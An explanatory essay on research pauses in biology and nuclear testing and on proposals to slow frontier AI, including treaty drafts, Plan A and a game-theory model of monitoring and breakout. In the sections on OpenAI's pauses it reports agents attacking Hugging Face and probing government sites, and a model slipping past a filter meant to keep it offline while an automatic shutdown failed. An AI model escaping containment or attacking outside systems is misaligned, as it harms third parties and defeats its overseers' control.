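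There was also little money at stake in 1974. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, started in 1976, and within two years several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977, a team in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. In 1978, a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because it had no access at home to the containment the American rules required. Genentech won the race with an insulin gene built from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover. All three groups still took the rules seriously, but a call for a complete halt would probably have met much more resistance in 1978 than in 1974.

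Later halts in virus research also relied on public funders. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which lasted about a year. In October 2014, the American government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. The funding halt affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, when a new review procedure was ready. Laboratories that didn't need American money could have continued such experiments.

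### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror-image bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of them. Proteins, for example, consist of "left-handed" building blocks. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, and in principle someone could eventually assemble a whole bacterium from such molecules.

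In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that making mirror-image bacteria could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror-image bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

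Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror-image cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up that line of research after studying the risks. People rarely ask for a ban on something they could build, and this gives the warning more weight than it would have had from outsiders.

The conditions for refusal are about as good here as they ever get. Few laboratories could do the work. The main commercial interest is in mirror-image molecules for drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly and chemists can make without a living cell. The bacterium would also harm whoever released it. It is still difficult to decide where research should stop. Researchers disagree about whether to build a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. It would make long mirror-image proteins easier to produce, but it would also be a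 large step towards a mirror-image cell.

Refusing to make mirror-image bacteria this early disrupts very little, since no company sells them and nobody's job depends on them. The drawback is that the evidence of danger is entirely theoretical, and if the biologists are wrong, they may never find out.

### A government that stops first

In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and continued testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times but ended it in February 1987.

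He tried again in October 1991, with the Cold War nearly over. France announced a halt the following spring, and in the autumn of 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, which President Clinton extended. France tested six more weapons in 1995–96 before stopping for good. But Russia and the United States went more than thirty years without another nuclear explosion, although either could have resumed testing at any time.

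The main difference was how much the American government still wanted to test. In 1985, it was developing new weapons and believed it needed the tests. By 1992, it had much less use for them. Seismographs also let each side check that the other had stopped. A halt by one government can give a rival that already has doubts a reason to stop, but it is much less likely to change the mind of a rival that expects to gain from continuing.

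### The open letter of 2023 and the staff statement of 2026

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. None of the leading developers stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

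Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but the time could also have gone into laws and methods of inspection, which didn't need better models. Recombinant DNA research was easy to halt partly because nobody had yet built a business on it, whereas by the time AI developers could learn a lot from a pause, hundreds of billions of dollars depended on carrying on.

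By July 2026, many employees of frontier AI companies wanted to be able to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 of them, warns that developers may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

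The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development. They say these tools do not exist today. They did not ask for a pause or promise one. Some of them have a great deal of influence over their own companies' pace, but they wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that nobody is willing to do so. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

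### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did slow down alone within weeks, though only in part. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next. On 7 August, it determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts practice tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date given, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

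OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training environments from the internet and to monitor much more of what its models were doing. The monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. It continues to use that computing power after training resumes, so the pause caused a lasting but modest slowdown.

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's policy, mostly written in 2023, had committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical threshold. So a promise made when it required no sacrifice seems to have had some effect three years later. But a company can change its promises, and OpenAI was already rewriting that policy when it announced the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety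 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and described the stronger safeguards the model would need. Ten days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) already referred to the model's launch.

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model got past a filter that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for more than two hours. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It also decided to abandon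 the training run involved and start a new one.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

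Both pauses resemble the one in 1974–75, since OpenAI stopped, worked out better containment and resumed. They were much shorter, about three weeks in total, which was long enough to fix particular faults but not to solve alignment. The company also decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough. Biologists helped write the NIH guidelines, but a biologist who ignored them risked losing a grant, and no funder had similar power over OpenAI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would help outsiders judge whether safeguards are good enough, as long as someone other than the developer could reject the documents.

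OpenAI's rivals did not join its August pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause. If so, pausing was partly in OpenAI's own interest. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned.

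### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei called for all frontier developers to slow down. He had changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, which could outpace people's ability to control it. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

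- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

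Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and did so without waiting for anyone else. This would not directly slow it down, but a company that later promised to slow down could use the evaluators to prove that it had. Amodei says training and technical progress would continue under the plan, but with enough time to make each model safe, so the plan is not a pause in the sense of a halt.

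ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would let them in too. Altman welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, agreed that development needs to slow down. His agreement is weak evidence of what his company will do, because he also signed the 2023 letter and started a rival developer a few months later.

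OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and will argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises that concrete proposals for pacing development will follow soon. None of these statements commits any company to a particular pace.

### Competitors, investors and antitrust law

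A company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. When Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, the company expected agreement with its rivals to be difficult, according to Siddiqui. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position could use some of the chips freed by a short training pause to serve paying customers, which would offset some of the revenue lost by pausing.

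Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public in what ABC News calls potentially record-breaking offerings, and people who buy shares in a fast-growing company expect it to keep growing. OpenAI has said it will not go public this year while it continues its safety work. This suggests a company can resist investors for a while, but probably not for several years, because both companies need outside money to pay for new data centres.

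If the companies respond to competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together, they may break the law. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and serving a good cause is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would make buildings unsafe. The rule exists because an agreement to delay a technology can just as easily protect the companies as the public. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls.

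On 18 September, six days after Amodei published the plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, since each company is free to do so for its own reasons and to say that it supports the idea. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about further talks.

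Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company that pauses alone needs neither, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Antitrust law therefore mainly hinders joint pauses, which would do more good than solo ones. A government could remove this obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself, since companies that obey the same rule are not conspiring.

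### The White House

The American government could impose a pause on all three developers of the strongest public models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei argued in June, before he called for a slowdown, that the government should be able to block dangerous AI.

Condon reports that in late September, the week OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way. A large lead could equally mean that the country can slow down and stay ahead. But the government would have a reason to slow down only if it believed the danger was real, and Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown.

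His opposition also makes voluntary pauses harder. The government may see a company that slows down as helping China, and the company can't count on officials to restrain its competitors later.

### Whether stopping alone makes things worse

Some people who take the risks seriously still oppose a unilateral pause, because they think it would hand the lead to a less careful developer. Suppose that whoever first builds a very powerful system determines how things turn out. A careful developer has a 60% chance of being first and would then cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10%. Its less careful rivals would do so with a probability of 20%. The total risk is

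0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

Now suppose that a pause lets the careful developer halve its own risk to 5%, but lowers its chance of being first to *p*. The total becomes

*p* × 5% + (1 − *p*) × 20%

This risk is below 14% as long as *p* is above 40%. With these invented numbers, the careful developer can give up almost a third of its chance of being first and still lower the risk. If a long pause cut that chance to 30%, the risk would rise to 15.5%, and the objection would be right.

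Whether a developer can pause and stay ahead depends largely on how long the pause is compared with its lead. If a company were four months ahead, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August would use up 14 days of its roughly 120-day lead. A two-year pause would use up any lead that a frontier developer now has. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that pauses for a month also misses more progress now than it would have a year ago. But rivals that mostly copy the leader would slow down somewhat too.

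A developer also has to judge for itself whether it is the careful one, and most developers probably think they are. In August, the company with the more cautious reputation was the one that said it didn't need to pause. If every developer reasons that stopping would only help a less careful rival, none will stop, even if all would prefer to. Outside evaluators could help by comparing the companies' safeguards and telling each company whether its rivals are really less careful.

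The objection also has little force when training itself is dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' computers, including Hugging Face's, from inside the company's own research environment. Keeping the agents running because a rival might do the same would not have protected those organisations.

Others argue that developers would simply catch up afterwards. Chips would keep getting better during the pause, researchers would keep having ideas, and a company could then train a much larger model in one step. If a pause lasts *T* months and the developer later makes up a fraction *h* of the progress it missed, the real delay is

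*T* × (1 − *h*)

If a developer pauses for six months and then recovers two-thirds of the lost progress, the pause delays AI by only two months. The sudden jump in progress could also be dangerous, because people would have less chance to notice problems in weaker models before encountering them in stronger ones.

How much a developer could recover depends on what it stopped. If it halted only large training runs, it could keep buying chips and testing new methods on small models, so *h* would be high. If it also stopped the research, or used its chips for customers, it would recover less. Progress also comes partly from building large models and seeing what goes wrong, which nobody can do during a pause. *h* is therefore probably well below 1 for a long halt, though nobody has measured it. Slowing down steadily, as Amodei proposes, would avoid most of the jump.

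A pause can be worthwhile even if the developer later catches up completely. Biologists quickly made up for the months they lost in 1974 and 1975, but by then they were working with weakened bacteria and better containment. OpenAI likewise restarted its training offline, with more monitoring. A company that only waits out a pause resumes with more chips but the same safeguards.

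## Pauses agreed between rival states

A country that pauses alone can wait only until its nearest rival catches up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause of many years therefore needs an agreement between the American and Chinese governments and some way to include other countries.

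### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop frontier development until researchers know how to continue safely, which might take decades. It would limit new training runs and also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on any existing model, so that developers could not keep improving old models. Runs large enough to need approval could use only methods from an approved list, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, had agreed in writing.

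The draft would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalent chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, such a cluster does about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would take two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At half speed, which is closer to what developers manage in practice, it would take four. Small owners could therefore do little harm with today's methods. But better algorithms would let them do more with the same chips, so the draft also forbids research that would advance general AI or make violations harder to detect.

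People could keep using today's models. The agreement's technical body could exempt larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

A council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each of the two could veto any lasting change. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost their trade in CFCs. If someone started a forbidden project, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt it.

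The draft is mainly meant to fix two weak conditions, the number of capable actors and the difficulty of detecting violations. It does much less about forgone benefit. Everyone would give up better models for an unknown number of years, and the United States would also give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

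Deciding when the halt should end is also hard. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Experts could argue for years about whether these had been met. Because each council member has a veto, one government could keep the limits in place after the other had lost patience, and the impatient one might leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys older treaties for better ways to settle this. START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and let either side leave with six months' notice. A fixed term makes the end date clear, but it may run out before anyone has solved alignment.

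### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a more permissive design called Plan A. It is a story about what could happen if the American government made only good decisions and everyone else behaved as they normally would. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let AI improve under shared limits. They pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035, then continue towards superintelligence in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade.

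The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both could audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment inside data centres built to keep them from escaping.

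Plan A is mainly an attempt to meet the condition that refusing a technology means giving up only modest benefits. The group behind it expects the economy to roughly double every year even during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. If that is even partly right, countries would give up far less than under a complete halt. Alexander argues that the plan would also favour China, because China is losing the race and the plan would enforce a tie.

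The plan does nothing to build a taboo, and it makes a late breakout more dangerous. By 2035 both countries would have AIs as good as the best human researchers, so a government that broke the agreement then would have less left to develop than one that broke a halt today. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on whether it was safe to raise the ceiling.

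Kokotajlo's group doesn't expect the plan to happen. The estimates in the interview are a 5–20% chance that it will, and about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if it does.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a much smaller restriction on 30 November, which would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks.

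Even if training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, while a wait of 14 days would allow 26. But the wait doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that policymakers consider limiting how far capabilities can rise in a given period. That would solve this problem, but only if people could agree on how to measure capability.

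A speed limit would be the easiest of these designs for companies to accept because they would give up very little. It might also draw some support from moral unease about AI improving itself. Its weakness is that violations would be hard to detect. Companies use their models for research on their own servers, so outsiders would depend on the embedded evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these evaluators among Amodei's five principles for legislation. An American law also wouldn't bind developers in China.

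*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's proposal a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate either Plan A or the halt drafted by Scher and colleagues. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

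Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If it needs only a year or two of extra work, a country with a good lead might manage much of that alone, but no country can manage ten years of it without an agreement.

### Why the response window shrinks

An agreement is safe for a country only if that country can detect a rival's breakout and react in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how this response window changes during a pause. The window is the time a party has to act after a rival's breakout before the rival's gain is decisive. Gan treats the follower's gain as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, so the leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

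In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, yet it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. About 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, let *u* be its progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Then

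catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If *u* is 3.9, copying provides about four-fifths of the progress and the right side is 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months of safety.

Suppose both countries pause but keep installing chips. Their models stay the same, and so does the gap between them. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root. If the follower breaks the pause after two years, it has 16 times as much computing power as when the pause began and does its own research four times as fast. It then catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the leader still appears just as far ahead.

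In this model, the window would stop shrinking if countries stopped adding chips. But people would have fewer chips for running the AI systems they were still allowed to use, so they would give up more during the pause.

### Monitoring that deters, at a price both will pay

A shorter window requires better monitoring, because inspectors have less time to discover a breakout while the discovery is still useful. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival does respond in time, both are back in the race and get 1.0. Let *D* be the chance of discovery within the window. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

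2.5 ≥ *D* × 1.0 + (1 − *D*) × 3.2

This holds if *D* is at least 32%. If inspectors make discoveries at random, averaging *m* a month, their chance of making at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To keep that chance at 32%, *m* has to double whenever *w* halves.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, where *m* is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a breakout. The table shows how quickly they would need to discover one.

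| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average discovery that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

By month 18.9, the monitoring that deters a breakout costs as much as the countries gain by pausing. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" up to this point. The date moves a lot when the inputs change:

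| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

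Equal safety research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more reason to keep it going. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts on schedule. If it costs twice as much, the countries will pay only for inspectors who take an average of 36 months to detect a breakout, which is too slow to deter one even on the first day.

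### What drives Gan's dates

These dates depend on several debatable assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the national values and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model still gives good reason to think that windows shrink while computing power grows.

One assumption is that overtaking the leader is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months as planned and still reaches the level of top experts first, in month 39.6. The breakout is a disaster for the leader only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for instance by attacking the leader's computer networks.

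The example also counts the money saved on development as a benefit of pausing and assumes that the loss from waiting is only a quarter as large. If the two were equal, the gain from pausing would fall from 1.5 to 0.9. The countries would then need a window of about 27 months under Gan's formulas, and the agreement could not begin. This assumption may be closer to the truth because the benefits forgone by pausing AI are so large.

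Cooperation is harder to sustain if the risk of catastrophe is either too high or too low. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, unrestrained development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, much higher than in Gan's example. With risks that high, the leader would at first rather let a cheat go ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made racing less deadly. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the threat is believable, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

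Gan's kind of deterrence is also weak. When inspectors do just enough to deter a breakout, an attempt would still succeed about 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, even the most monitoring the countries would pay for has only a 49% chance of discovering a breakout in time. Those odds might restrain a government that weighs them carefully, but they wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks a single breakout could be fatal.

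The model may be too pessimistic in assuming that Gan's follower breaks out with its normal research programme. Under Plan A, inspectors would be watching nearly all of the follower's chips, so it would have to cheat with the few it had hidden. Alexander reports an estimate that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gaining a decisive advantage is harder than catching up with a paused leader, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the model's 12 months. But the gap between them shows how much an agreement would gain from finding almost every chip.

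Plan A's enforced tie might persuade China to sign, but the model also implies that it would make the agreement harder to keep. When two countries are equal, either can get ahead as soon as it breaks out, so the window for cooperation depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation between equals is supportable until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, it is never supportable. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, so it would need much cheaper or better monitoring than Gan assumes.

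### Washington and Beijing

President Trump's refusal to slow down rests partly on the American lead over China, but his view that fears of AI are overblown may matter more. If one government sees no risk of catastrophe, its gain from a joint pause in Gan's formulas falls from 1.5 to 0.6, which is just the money it saves, and the window it needs grows from about 7 months to 54. Both governments have to want the agreement, so one that doesn't believe in the danger can prevent it.

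Chinese experts have sounded more willing. *MAD problem* describes an April 2026 event at the US Capitol with Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who runs Beijing's AI safety institute. Both called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow it down. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said. China has also promoted international cooperation on AI, including a United Nations body, since shortly after ChatGPT appeared. But advisers can't commit their government, and Chinese experts tend to see AI more as a source of economic growth than as a weapon, so they may not want to give much of it up.

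Beijing rejected Amodei's September plan. China had little reason to like the plan, since Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should offer a mutual deal and be ready to threaten Chinese trade if China refuses. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but a country that signs under pressure has a reason to leave the deal once the pressure no longer hurts, for example when it can make enough advanced chips itself.

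Agreeing on where each country should stop is probably the hardest part of the bargain. If both froze where they are, the United States would keep its lead, and if both worked up to the same ceiling, China would catch up. Each country has said it won't accept the outcome that favors the other.

Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda as Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to meet in September 2026, according to *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026). Days before the planned summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, including a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that affect national security, according to the newsletter *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (Prompt Guy, 2026). Bessent expected the two sides to meet again in about two months. As of early December, the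 two countries have no agreement to slow AI development.

An alert system could still be useful. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach nearly three months late. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network and nobody explained, China might reasonably think the United States had attacked it.

People disagree about how much more the dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to produce some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating it like an arms-control negotiation. IFP, an American think tank, takes a middle position and recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. This seems the most sensible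 of the three, because inspectors will need verification equipment whichever kind of agreement comes later, and neither country has to slow down to develop it.

### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the governments that matter most for a pause, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

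Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. It plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has gone further, calling for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

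None of these is a pause, but they could help prepare for one, mainly by getting governments used to reporting incidents and letting outsiders check their claims. The Manchester Compact has the best chance of including both great powers, though a text that all of the G20 can accept will probably be vague.

### Whether the two governments could agree

A joint pause doesn't require friendship or trust, which is the best reason for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while each was preparing to destroy the other. Two governments control most of what matters in frontier AI, and a system that escaped human control would threaten both. If both governments believed this, each would prefer pausing together to racing, and the main problem left would be inspection. Positions can also change quickly, as Amodei's did after the attack on Hugging Face.

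Sceptics can point out that the superpowers limited weapons they already had in abundance, when a few more would have made little difference. In a pause on frontier AI, each country would give up its next advance without being sure how much it was worth. Agreements between hostile governments also tend to be fragile. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted less than three years before the United States withdrew. START took nine years to negotiate, on and off, even though satellites could count the weapons it covered.

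The governments may not have that much time with AI, and preparation can shorten only part of the process. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. If the governments waited for a disaster before starting on it, they would spend those years either racing or pausing without being able to check on each other.
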